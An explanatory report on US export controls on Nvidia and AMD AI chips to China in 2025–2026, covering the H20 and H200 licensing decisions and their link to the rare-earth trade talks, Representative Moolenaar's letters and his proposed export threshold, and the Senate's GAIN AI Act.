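# Congressional Republican China hawks and the trading of AI chip export controls

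## How AI chip controls entered the trade talks with China

US export controls on AI chips limit who abroad may buy the processors that train and run AI models. Since 2022, the US government has blocked sales of the most advanced chips to China to slow the growth of Chinese AI for military and civilian use. In 2025, the second Trump administration began to loosen some of the limits while bargaining with Beijing over tariffs and rare earths, metals that carmakers and chipmakers need and whose supply China largely controls. Some of the loudest objections came from other Republicans.

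Four Republicans led the China hawks in Congress, meaning here lawmakers who put limiting China's military and technological power ahead of commercial gain from trade with it. John Moolenaar of Michigan chairs the House Select Committee on China, which deals with competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana sits on the Armed Services Committee, Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas chairs the Intelligence Committee, and Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska chairs the Foreign Relations subcommittee on East Asia. Their best chance of making law has been the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill. Congress passes it every year, so members attach measures that might not pass on their own.

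### Chips and licences

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run AI models, usually in a data centre. US rules measure these chips largely by total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth. TPP is the number of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which data moves between the processor and its memory. Bandwidth matters because much of a large model's running time goes to fetching data, so makers pair AI chips with high-bandwidth memory, which is fast and expensive.

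Three Nvidia products recur in the dispute. Nvidia designed the weakest, the H20, for the Chinese market so that it would fit under earlier US limits. Mobile World Live reported an analyst's estimate that the H20 had 14 per cent of the computing throughput of one of the company's high-end chips, though its links to other chips are fast. The H200 is much stronger. The Commerce Department later set ceilings of 21,000 for total processing performance (TPP) and 6,500 gigabytes per second for memory bandwidth, and gave the H200 as an example of a chip that falls under them. The Blackwell generation is more powerful still, and the administration has kept it off the Chinese market.

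To ship a controlled chip, a company applies for an export licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls. The application names the item, the buyer and the use, and BIS and other agencies decide whether to approve it. The outcome depends largely on the review policy they apply. Under a "presumption of denial", they reject an application unless there is strong reason to grant it. Under "case-by-case" review, they weigh each application on its merits. An administration can therefore open a market without taking a chip off the control list, by changing the review policy or granting the licences.

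Congress has no part in this because it passed the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, part of a defence bill, which lets the executive decide which goods need a licence and on what terms. The act also exempts those decisions from the usual duty to publish a draft and invite comment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened the Chinese market to the H200, took effect the day it was published. Congress can undo such a rule against the president's wishes only by passing a law and, if he vetoes it, overriding the veto with a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

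### From the H20 ban to the Busan truce

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the H20 chip to China, and five days later that the requirement would last for "the indefinite future". NVIDIA (2025) told investors in a stock-market filing that the government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nothing said in April suggested a bargain of any kind. Nellis and Freifeld, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, reported that the order also covered the MI308, made by Nvidia's rival AMD. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, in a quarter when the H20 had brought in $4.6 billion, about a tenth of its revenue (NVIDIA, 2025).

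In June, after trade talks in Geneva and London, a senator asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent whether the administration was trading chips for minerals. "There is no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths," he replied, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025), and he offered the H20 ban as proof. A month later the ban was gone. Nvidia announced on 14 July that the government had promised it licences, and Bessent now called the H20 restriction "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". The president's AI adviser, David Sacks, also placed the reversal within the trade negotiation, as Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025) recorded. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was blunter still in remarks that The Japan Times printed: "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets." (Rare earths go into strong magnets.)

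China's commerce ministry gave a different account. It said on 18 July that Washington had already lifted the restrictions discussed in London and had then approved the H20 on its own initiative (translated in Wang (2025), *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says*). Both sides had reason to slant their accounts. American officials under attack for the decision needed to show that they had got something for it, and Beijing would not have wanted to be seen making concessions for a chip it hoped its companies would stop needing. The claim that the July 2025 approval was part of a trade therefore rests on the word of three senior American officials, and China denies it. Even by claiming such a trade, the officials broke with past practice. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, wrote at the time that China had spent more than 40 years trying to make security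 controls negotiable and had "finally succeeded".

In August 2025, Trump said he had told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, "I want you to pay us as a country something", had asked for 20 per cent of H20 sales in China, and had settled for 15 (OPB, *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%*, 2025). AMD accepted the same terms. The government was selling permission to export for revenue, and Trump described it that way. The headline of Associated Press' *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025) called the arrangement potentially unconstitutional, and the Constitution does forbid taxes on exports. Two weeks later, Nvidia's finance chief said the government had voiced an "expectation" of the money but had published no regulation to collect it (Fortune, 2025). Trump also floated a Blackwell chip for China with "30% to 50% off of it" (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

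The clearest trade of a control for a Chinese concession involved the "affiliates rule" rather than AI chip licences. BIS issued the rule in late September 2025, extending the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm they owned by half or more. Firstpost's *'Giveaway of key national security tools'* (2025) cited an estimate that this reached some 20,000 more Chinese companies. In October China announced sweeping new controls on rare earths. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the terms they agreed. China would suspend the October controls, issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals, and buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028. The United States would cut its fentanyl-related tariffs by ten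 percentage points and suspend the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November. The listed terms do not mention AI chips, but the affiliates rule existed partly to stop blacklisted buyers from getting American technology through subsidiaries, so its suspension mattered for chips too.

### The H200 and the meetings of 2026

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, and AMD its comparable MI325X, in return for a 25 per cent cut for the government. BIS issued a rule allowing this on 15 January 2026, accompanied by a tariff, according to JD Supra. BIS had presumed it would deny export licences for these chips, but it now reviews applications case by case for chips under the rule's two performance ceilings, subject to conditions. The exporter must certify that the sales will not make any American customer wait longer, and that its total shipments of the product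 to China will not exceed half of what it has shipped to American users. The buyer may not be military and must screen remote users of the chips. An independent laboratory must test each shipment in the United States.

That last condition also helps the government collect revenue. Chips made abroad have to enter the United States before they go on to China, and the day before the rule took effect Trump signed a 25 per cent tariff on advanced chips passing through for re-export. This gave the government a way to collect its share that did not look like an export tax. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also gave a policy reason, saying in a statement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (BIS, 2026).

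The evidence on the H200 fits a sale for revenue better than a trade for Chinese concessions, although Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the controls a "bargaining chip in tariff negotiations". The December announcement included a fee but no Chinese concession. In mid-January, the week the new rule came out, Chinese customs told agents that the chip could not enter the country, according to a Reuters report cited in The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China*. China would probably not have blocked the chip if it had traded rare earths for it. Licences followed in May 2026, but Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) put H200 sales to China at under 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter.

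Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December, including a state visit to Washington in September and a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. They kept renewing the Busan exchange. Bessent said in September that the truce would run to 10 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed the affiliates rule until 10 January, with effect from 9 November. China extended its own suspension by two months on the same day, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), so a control was again traded for minerals, but for a shorter period.

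On 16 November the administration tightened the controls with a rule on remote access, the use of chips in another country's data centre over the internet without importing them. Chinese AI companies had been legally renting American chips this way in South-East Asia. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre giving Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 570 chips at the January ceiling. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, because of the risk of diversion to buyers or countries not authorised to have the chips.

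The rule won no concessions from China and raised no money. It took effect on the day of the Shenzhen summit, which ended without a new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). Commerce had also been slow to restrict Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. "I understand both sides of it," he said, in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). If he was right, the effort to preserve the trade truce had delayed restrictions on a suspected smuggler, even though no deal required the delay.

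### The case for selling

The administration and Nvidia both argue that China will have AI chips whatever Washington does, because Huawei already makes them. They say that Chinese developers who can buy American chips will write their software for those chips and come back for the next ones. Otherwise, they argue, Huawei gets a captive home market, and with the proceeds it can improve its products and sell them around the world. Quartz reported that Lutnick wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack", while staying a step ahead of what Chinese firms could build. Bessent worried about a Huawei "digital Belt and Road", a reference to China's programme of building ports and railways abroad, and he used the phrase again in the interview on which Fortune (2025) is based.

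Huang has said that the controls cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95 to 50 per cent, and the lost sales would have helped pay for the next generation of chips. In a July 2025 speech covered by Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025), Moolenaar granted the points about funding and American standards, but held that keeping American hardware from the Chinese military mattered more.

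Ganglani (2026), in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, recalls that China's 2025 restrictions on rare earths threatened factory production in the United States and Europe. Such harm comes within months, while the harm from selling a second-rate chip is slow and open to dispute. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that H200 sales were capped, that Blackwell chips remained excluded, and that China already had chips that could do the military work people feared.

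Bessent justified the H20 sales by saying that Chinese makers probably had an equivalent, and Trump called the chip obsolete. But China would have little reason to trade rare earths for a chip it could already make. If Beijing was willing to make that trade, the chip was presumably useful for Chinese AI.

The dependence argument also works only if China is willing to buy. Rhodium Group, a research firm, observed in 2025 that keeping China dependent on American technology conflicted with China's own drive to stop relying on it, and the fate of the H200 at Chinese customs supports this. Chinese companies, however, rented enough American computing power abroad to prompt a new rule, so they want it even when their government disapproves.

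How much export controls add to the American lead in compute (total processing power) depends on how well Chinese chipmaking does. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates the ratio of compute installed in the United States to that available to Chinese firms. In a scenario where Washington makes a deal with Beijing and lets Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies, the American lead in 2030 is fivefold if Chinese chipmaking struggles and threefold if it does well. With strict enforcement and no H200 licences, the lead is seventeenfold if Chinese chipmaking struggles and fivefold if it does well. Controls therefore add most to the American lead when Huawei and its suppliers fail to catch up. The two camps disagree about whether controls themselves make that failure less likely.

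### A hypothetical offer

Under the rules in force in early December 2026, the president could offer Beijing licences for 100,000 H200s in return for guaranteed rare-earth shipments. He could also make a more generous offer of licences for 100,000 Blackwell chips.

Neither the H200 offer nor the Blackwell offer would need a vote in Congress. The H200 offer fits the January rule. Nvidia would have to show that it had shipped at least 200,000 H200s to American users, to stay within the 50 per cent cap, and that no American order would be delayed, which may be harder to certify when chips are scarce. The Blackwell offer would face a presumption of denial, but that is only BIS policy, which BIS could rewrite in a day, as it did for the H200.

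## Moolenaar's letters against selling the H20 and H200

Between July 2025 and January 2026, John Moolenaar sent at least five letters to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about AI chips and China. The Select Committee on China can hold hearings and demand documents but cannot send a bill to the House floor, so the letters could have an effect only through argument and publicity.

### The H20 against Chinese chips

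Moolenaar sent the first letter on 18 July 2025, four days after Nvidia announced that it expected licences for the H20. He argued that the H20 should be judged by how much it adds to what Chinese buyers can already get at home in large numbers, because the controls exist to hold back the Chinese military's AI (House Select Committee on China, 2025). Defenders of the sale had stressed how far the H20 fell short of Nvidia's best products, which Moolenaar called "the wrong comparison."

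Moolenaar wrote that the H20 "significantly outperforms" anything Huawei could make, particularly in high-bandwidth memory. That is true of memory but not of raw processing. The H20 moves data to and from memory at 4 terabytes a second, against roughly 3.2 for Huawei's Ascend 910C, but it performs only 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, against about 780 trillion for the 910C. Faster memory helps most with inference, the running of a finished model to answer queries. According to ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20*, the H20's peak output in inference is 20 per cent higher than even that of the H100, one of Nvidia's high-end chips.

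To compare quantities, Moolenaar used an estimate that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Congress in June that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. American companies were expected to deploy over 14 million AI chips that year, 70 times as many. Moolenaar cited CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* for the 14 million and did not say which kinds of chip it covered, so the ratio is rough. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, compared computing power instead. It assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025 and put the computing power of that output at 5 per cent of Nvidia's. On Kessler's figure the share would be little more than 1 per cent, which is close to Moolenaar's ratio.

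Moolenaar concluded that if Chinese companies could not buy the H20, Huawei would not have enough chips to sell them instead. Chinese orders for the H20 support this conclusion. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* counted more than 1.3 million H20s awaiting export to Chinese companies, over six times Huawei's expected output for the year.

He also named two companies that had already used the H20. One was DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models rivalled some of the best American ones in early 2025 despite using far less computing power. Moolenaar wrote that H20s "directly enabled" its reasoning model, R1, and cited his own committee's report as evidence. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* recounts that some observers took DeepSeek's success to mean that chip controls had failed, while others wanted to extend the controls to inference chips like the H20.

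The other company was Tencent, which had reportedly trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s. Moolenaar suspected a breach of the rules on supercomputers, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) had tightened. He wrote that Tencent had "almost certainly" used one or more clusters of over 200 petaflops, or roughly 4,550 H20s. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second, so the chip count matches the H20's rated speed for 32-bit arithmetic, 44 trillion operations a second.

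The export regulations define a supercomputer as a system with at least 200 petaflops at 32 bits, or 100 at 64 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. Moolenaar's arithmetic is right, but he left out the volume limit. He also wrote of "one or more" clusters, but two separate clusters of 3,000 H20s would each fall below the threshold. The Institute for Progress, his source, called a breach "very likely", so the charge against Tencent was a reasonable inference, but a violation had not been established.

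Moolenaar asked for a briefing by 8 August on eight topics, including how many H20s would go to China and to whom, what had changed since the ban, and how much the Chinese military would gain if the chips were diverted.

### The rolling technical threshold

In the same letter, Moolenaar suggested a "floating technical benchmark" for exports. He set out the full two-part proposal, which he now called a "rolling technical threshold", in a letter on 25 August that the House Select Committee on China (2025) also published.

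The first was a ceiling on each chip's performance. American companies could sell chips to China that were at most marginally better than the best chip China could make "at a commercially relevant scale". BIS would compare chips on total processing performance, performance density (roughly, processing performance per unit of chip area), the speed of links between chips, and memory bandwidth. It would draw on a yearly intelligence assessment of Chinese chipmaking.

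The second was a cap on China's total compute at 10 per cent of America's, counting Chinese-made chips and chips sold into China. Moolenaar feared "death by a thousand sub‑threshold chips" without the cap, since a buyer can link many weaker chips into a powerful system.

Suppose that China's best mass-produced chip scores 100 on every measure, and that "marginally better" means 10 per cent. Nvidia could sell chips that scored up to 110. Suppose also that American compute equals 10 million of the Chinese chips and Chinese compute equals 700,000. The cap would be one million, leaving room for 300,000 more, or about 270,000 of Nvidia's slightly better chips. If Huawei made another 300,000 the next year and American compute did not grow, Nvidia could sell nothing. If American compute grew by half that year, the cap would rise to 1.5 million and Nvidia could resume sales.

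Moolenaar wanted to allow some sales. He told Lutnick that selling chips to Chinese firms "can help continue their reliance on hardware". In his July speech he had said such a benchmark would let American companies "retain market share, shape software ecosystems and set global AI norms", as Nextgov reported. He would also have let Chinese customers rent chips from American cloud companies up to the same ceiling, because those companies could log each job and shut out military users. American buyers would get priority.

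Moolenaar and the administration therefore both wanted to keep Chinese developers on American hardware, but disagreed about how good that hardware should be. Lutnick had described the H20 as Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and Trump had talked of a Blackwell with up to half its performance removed. Moolenaar rejected both standards because they would let China buy better chips whenever American chips improved, regardless of what Chinese factories could make. He argued that selling China chips even "moderately better" than its own would hurt the American companies that develop AI models and rent out compute.

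Inside Trade's *Moolenaar AI chip export idea eyed cautiously* (2025) collected early reactions. Security advocates renewed their calls for strict prohibitions. One objection was that the United States was unlikely to create a lasting dependency that China "desperately wants to avoid". A ceiling that rises as Huawei's chips improve would also reward Chinese progress with better American chips. A technology trade group praised the idea but pressed for a quick replacement for the "diffusion rule", a Biden-era scheme for controlling AI chip exports worldwide.

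The low ceiling was a problem for anyone who wanted more trade, because Nvidia would have to offer a chip barely better than Huawei's to customers whose government wanted them to buy Huawei. Even the H20 might not have qualified, since its memory bandwidth is about 25 per cent higher than that of Huawei's 910C.

### Licence fees and the Blackwell

When Trump disclosed in August that the government would take 15 per cent of H20 sales, Moolenaar said there were "questions about the legal basis". Axios' *Trump draws GOP criticism on Nvidia AI chip deal* (2025) reports that he also warned against a precedent that "incentivizes the Government to grant licenses". In Semafor's *Republican China hawk dings Trump on chips* (2025), White House spokesman Kush Desai said the administration could both raise "historic revenue" and protect national security. That statement did not address Moolenaar's concern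 that earning money from each approval gives the government a reason to approve.

Moolenaar's harshest words came on 29 October, the day before Trump met Xi in Busan. Trump had said he might discuss Nvidia's "super-duper" Blackwell chip. Moolenaar said that letting China buy Nvidia's most advanced chip would be like "handing Iran weapons-grade uranium", according to StratNews Global's *US Experts Oppose Nvidia Chip Sales To China*. Nvidia replied that China had "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications".

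The likely product was the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress said a Chinese buyer could make up the difference in performance by buying twice as many, probably for the same total price. Fist and his co-authors estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026. Approving the B30A would cut that ratio to less than four, and in the most aggressive export scenario China would gain slightly more than the United States. These ratios cover only the compute added in one year, so they vary much more between scenarios than ratios of all installed chips would.

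Trump returned from Busan without agreeing to sell China the Blackwell, and Moolenaar praised the "successful trip". In a statement on 30 October (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2025), he called China's rare-earth controls "a loaded gun pointed at our economy" and welcomed progress for farmers and on fentanyl. He did not mention chips. He also did not mention the suspension of the affiliates rule, although the White House had not yet published its list of terms.

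### Huawei's output and the H200

On 12 December, four days after Trump approved the H200, Moolenaar disputed the White House's reported reasoning in a letter to Lutnick, which the House Select Committee on China (2025) released. Officials had found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which uses Blackwell chips, and they expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. Moolenaar replied that the Huawei system matched Nvidia's only by using more than five times as many chips, 384 against 72. He thought total compute was a better measure than the performance of one machine, because a country short of chips cannot build many such systems.

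He also doubted that Huawei could make the 910C in those numbers. Analysts at TechInsights had found that the chip contained critical parts from Taiwan's TSMC and the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. He wrote that TSMC had made nearly three million chips for a Huawei shell company, but that a crackdown had ended that supply. He also called Huawei's next chip, the 910D, a step backwards, and took it as a "tacit admission" that Chinese factories could not match the 910C at scale.

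Other analysts also saw limits on Huawei. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identified high-bandwidth memory as its bottleneck. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026, it would produce about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. So even if Moolenaar underestimated what Chinese factories could produce, the White House's production estimate did not show that China was close to catching up.

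Moolenaar asked for a briefing on the evidence behind the decision by 15 January. BIS published the H200 rule that day.

In his next letter, dated 14 January and published by the House Select Committee on China (2026), he first praised the condition that Chinese sales must not delay American orders. He had asked for nearly the same condition in August, and the pending GAIN AI Act also proposed it. But he doubted that anyone could meet it during a worldwide memory shortage. The H200 uses the same type of high-bandwidth memory as some Blackwell chips. Chinese firms had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Making the other 1.3 million would require memory that could otherwise go into chips for Americans.

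The shortage continued, and in May the think tank CNAS (2026) called AI chip production a "binding constraint" on the growth of compute. But the argument does not rule out every sale. Nvidia could fill an order for 100,000 H200s from the stock Moolenaar described, without using any new memory, if no American customer was waiting for those chips.

Moolenaar went further on 28 January, after obtaining documents from Nvidia. In a letter published by the House Select Committee on China (2026), he described how Nvidia engineers had helped DeepSeek train its V3 model efficiently on H800s, an older chip Nvidia had designed for China. V3 was the base for R1, so he was now crediting a different chip from the one in his July letter, though DeepSeek may have used H20s for later work on R1.

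Moolenaar conceded that DeepSeek had seemed an ordinary civilian company at the time and was on no American blacklist. Reports that Chinese military bodies were using its models appeared only later, he wrote. He argued that if Nvidia could not foresee this, no exporter could reliably certify that a Chinese buyer's chips would serve no military purpose. He therefore wanted the rule enforced strictly, "even if such enforcement effectively prevents H200 exports to the PRC altogether". He also asked Commerce to restrict the use of Chinese AI models in the United States.

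But in the case he described, the military did not obtain Nvidia's chips. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models for free, including an army, so checking who buys or rents chips would not have prevented that. Only selling DeepSeek fewer or weaker chips might have, which supports his threshold more than tighter certification.

Nvidia had described its work with DeepSeek as a way to "improve NVIDIA's products". Jensen Huang had said the previous July that "we don't have to worry" about the Chinese military using American chips. Commerce licensed H200 sales in May, but in November it restricted the offshore renting of American chips, a gap in the controls that Moolenaar had raised in August 2025.

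### Whether China could be held to 10 per cent

Moolenaar's limit of 10 per cent requires the United States to have at least ten times China's computing power. In December 2025 he wrote that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, citing the research group Epoch AI, which put China's share at about 15 per cent. On those figures China already had a fifth of America's compute, twice his limit, though Epoch AI's data covered only a sample of large clusters. By October 2026, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) put the American advantage at nine to one, which means China had about 11 per cent as much compute as the United States.

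Rhodium Group is less optimistic. It estimates that the American lead in 2027 will be about sixfold without strict enforcement, which would give China 17 per cent of the American total. Cracking down on smuggling and remote access and ending H200 licences would double the lead to twelvefold and reduce China's figure to 8 per cent. Even under strict enforcement, a strong expansion of Chinese chipmaking would raise that figure to 20 per cent by 2030. American export policy could not then keep China under Moolenaar's cap, because Chinese factories alone would have filled it.

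Rhodium's count is also broader than the one Moolenaar proposed in August. It includes computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad, while his covered only chips made in China or sold into it. He did not say whether he would count smuggled chips, which are numerous. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. Moolenaar's measure would therefore show a lower Chinese share than Rhodium's, perhaps below 10 per cent, even though Chinese developers had just as much computing power.

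The January rule's 50 per cent cap, by contrast, does not depend on what China already has. CNAS (2026) calculated in January that China could buy up to 850,000 H200s under it.

Moolenaar turned the threshold into a bill, announced in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026). The draft text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), closes the counting gap by adding remote access to the total, and it lowers the cap to 5 per cent. Officials would presume denial above that level. The bill also sets the ceiling for each chip at 110 per cent of the best Chinese one, but a Chinese chip counts only if it is made in China in numbers that meet at least a quarter of Chinese demand. If no Chinese chip qualifies, Commerce must refuse every application.

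The bill has not become law. If it did, the new limits could take up to a year to take effect, and until then the president could offer Beijing 100,000 H200s under the existing rules. After that he could not, because even if the 910C qualified, the ceiling on memory bandwidth would be about 3.5 terabytes a second, and the H200 reaches 4.8. The limits would also rule out the Blackwell offer. The president could still offer weaker chips, but each licence would have to overcome a presumption of denial, because a 5 per cent cap requires a lead of 20 to one and Rhodium's highest estimate is 17.

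### Bargaining with controls

Moolenaar objected to the 15 per cent fee because he did not want the government to profit from granting licences. He did not extend this objection to bargaining with Beijing, and none of the five letters mentions tariffs or rare earths. Lutnick had said in the same week as the July letter that the H20 was part of a deal for magnets, but Moolenaar asked only for "the rationale for this policy change".

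His silence may have been tactical. A Republican chairman trying to persuade a Republican cabinet had good reason not to attack the president's negotiations, and he filled the later letters with praise for Trump's AI policy. But his proposals also leave room for a trade. Under the August threshold, a president could still offer Beijing any chip below the ceiling in return for minerals, as long as China stayed under the cap. Moolenaar told the administration before Busan that "we cannot sell the latest advanced AI chips to our country's primary adversary". He was objecting to which chips Trump might sell and to whom, regardless of what China offered in return.

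## The GAIN AI Act and the SAFE Chips Act

In his letters, Moolenaar could only ask Lutnick to change policy, but Senators Jim Banks and Pete Ricketts tried to change the law. Banks's GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence) would have given American customers priority over Chinese customers in buying AI chips. Ricketts's SAFE Chips Act would have stopped sales of the more advanced chips to China regardless of American demand.

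### What a seller had to certify

Banks and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, first offered GAIN on 2 September 2025 as an amendment to the defence bill. That version, printed in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), would have required sellers to get a licence to send an advanced chip anywhere outside a list of mostly allied countries. It also included a non-binding statement that Commerce should refuse licences for the most powerful chips, including any with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more.

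On 6 November, Banks introduced a narrower version as a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). He dropped the statement about the most powerful chips. The licence requirement now applied only to buyers located or headquartered in "countries of concern", a group of about two dozen that includes China. It covered data-centre chips that were already on the control list or that reached any of several thresholds, including a TPP of 4,800 and a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second. The H20 far exceeds the bandwidth threshold, so the bill would have applied to it as well as to the H200 and the Blackwell chips.

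A seller applying for a licence had to certify that:

- it had given American buyers the right of first refusal;
- it had no backlog of American orders for the same chip, or for a comparable one that relied on a similar production process or supply;
- it could not reasonably foresee that the export would cause such a backlog, or reduce production capacity for Americans, in the following 12 months;
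- it was not giving foreign buyers better prices or terms than Americans.

The bill required Commerce to reject any application that lacked the certification and gave the president no power to waive this requirement. The version the Senate passed in October had similar conditions, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025).

The November bill also loosened some controls. A "trusted" American company could ship chips without the usual export licence to its own data centres anywhere outside the countries of concern, as long as it kept ownership and control of them. To qualify, it had to guard against diversion, submit to yearly audits or attestations, and keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. Investors from countries of concern could own no more than 10 per cent of the company. Large cloud companies stood to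 gain most, and Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that Amazon and Microsoft liked the changes.

### One order under the bill

Suppose a Chinese company wants 10,000 H200s. Nvidia publishes a notice that the chips are available, but need not name the customer or the price. American buyers get at least 15 business days to respond. A start-up in Texas asks for 2,000 and then has another 15 business days to take "material steps" towards the purchase, perhaps by paying a deposit. If it does, Nvidia must give it preference, leaving 8,000 chips for the Chinese buyer.

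Nvidia then has to check its order book. An American cloud company was due to receive Blackwell chips in March and is still waiting in June. If the two chips depend on the same scarce memory or production lines, Commerce could treat them as comparable and the late order as a backlog. In that case, Nvidia could not sign the certification, and Commerce would have to refuse the licence for all 8,000 chips.

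The bill counted an order as backlog only if it was documented and the seller could not fill it within normal commercial lead times. If the cloud company had placed its order last week and the normal delivery time was six months, there would be no backlog and Nvidia could certify. Commerce could still refuse the licence under its own review policy.

The backlog test was much stricter than the right of first refusal because a single overdue order could block every sale of comparable chips to China. An American buyer using first refusal could take only the chips it was willing to pay for.

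### Whether there was a shortage

Nvidia said that the bill was "trying to solve a problem that does not exist". Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* set out the dispute shortly before the Senate vote. Jensen Huang had told investors that "everything is sold out", but Nvidia later distinguished chip sales from cloud rentals and said that selling the H20 did not affect its supply of other products. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) countered that demand for chips had exceeded supply since 2022, so any chip sold to China would have meant one fewer for customers elsewhere.

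Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, argued that Nvidia could make more Blackwells instead of H20s because the H20 shared components and factories with the company's better chips. This is a good argument about future production, but it doesn't apply to the H20s that Nvidia had already built for China and could not turn into anything else.

Brookings, a think tank that takes donations from both Amazon and Microsoft, went against their position in *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025). The paper argued that Chinese customers would offer less for chips if an American buyer could take them at the last minute. It also warned that regulators could use hindsight to punish a seller for failing to foresee a backlog, even if an outside manufacturer caused it. The second objection is more serious because the bill left much of the definition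 of "backlog" to later regulations.

Brookings also argued that American companies were short of electricity rather than chips, and quoted Microsoft's finance chief to that effect. If so, few would have used their right of first refusal, and the bill would have done little to stop exports. By 2026, however, memory was scarce around the world, and the backlog test would probably have blocked many exports.

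CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* compared GAIN to the Biden-era diffusion rule, and Huang called GAIN "even more detrimental" than that rule, as quoted in TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*. The comparison fits the September text, which had a nearly worldwide licence requirement, better than the November text, which made it easier for trusted American companies to send chips to most of the world.

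### In and out of the defence bill

GAIN appealed to Republicans who disliked the H20 sales but did not want to attack Trump. Banks called it "simply an American first amendment", and his spokesperson said in Axios's *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* that the senator "trusts the president's judgment" on China. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbied for the bill, described it more directly as a way for Congress to "take back some control" over exports without opposing the president's H20 policy.

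The White House opposed the measure anyway. Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, had put it in his manager's amendment, a package of supposedly uncontroversial changes. In September David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, urged Senate Republicans to remove it and repeated the administration's warning about Huawei. The administration also feared that GAIN would conflict with its recent chip deals with China, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). It evidently thought that even a rule about who could buy chips first would limit what it could promise Beijing.

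The Senate passed its defence bill, which included the GAIN AI Act, by 77 votes to 20 on 9 October. Senators were voting on the whole bill, so the result is weak evidence of how many would have defied the White House over chips.

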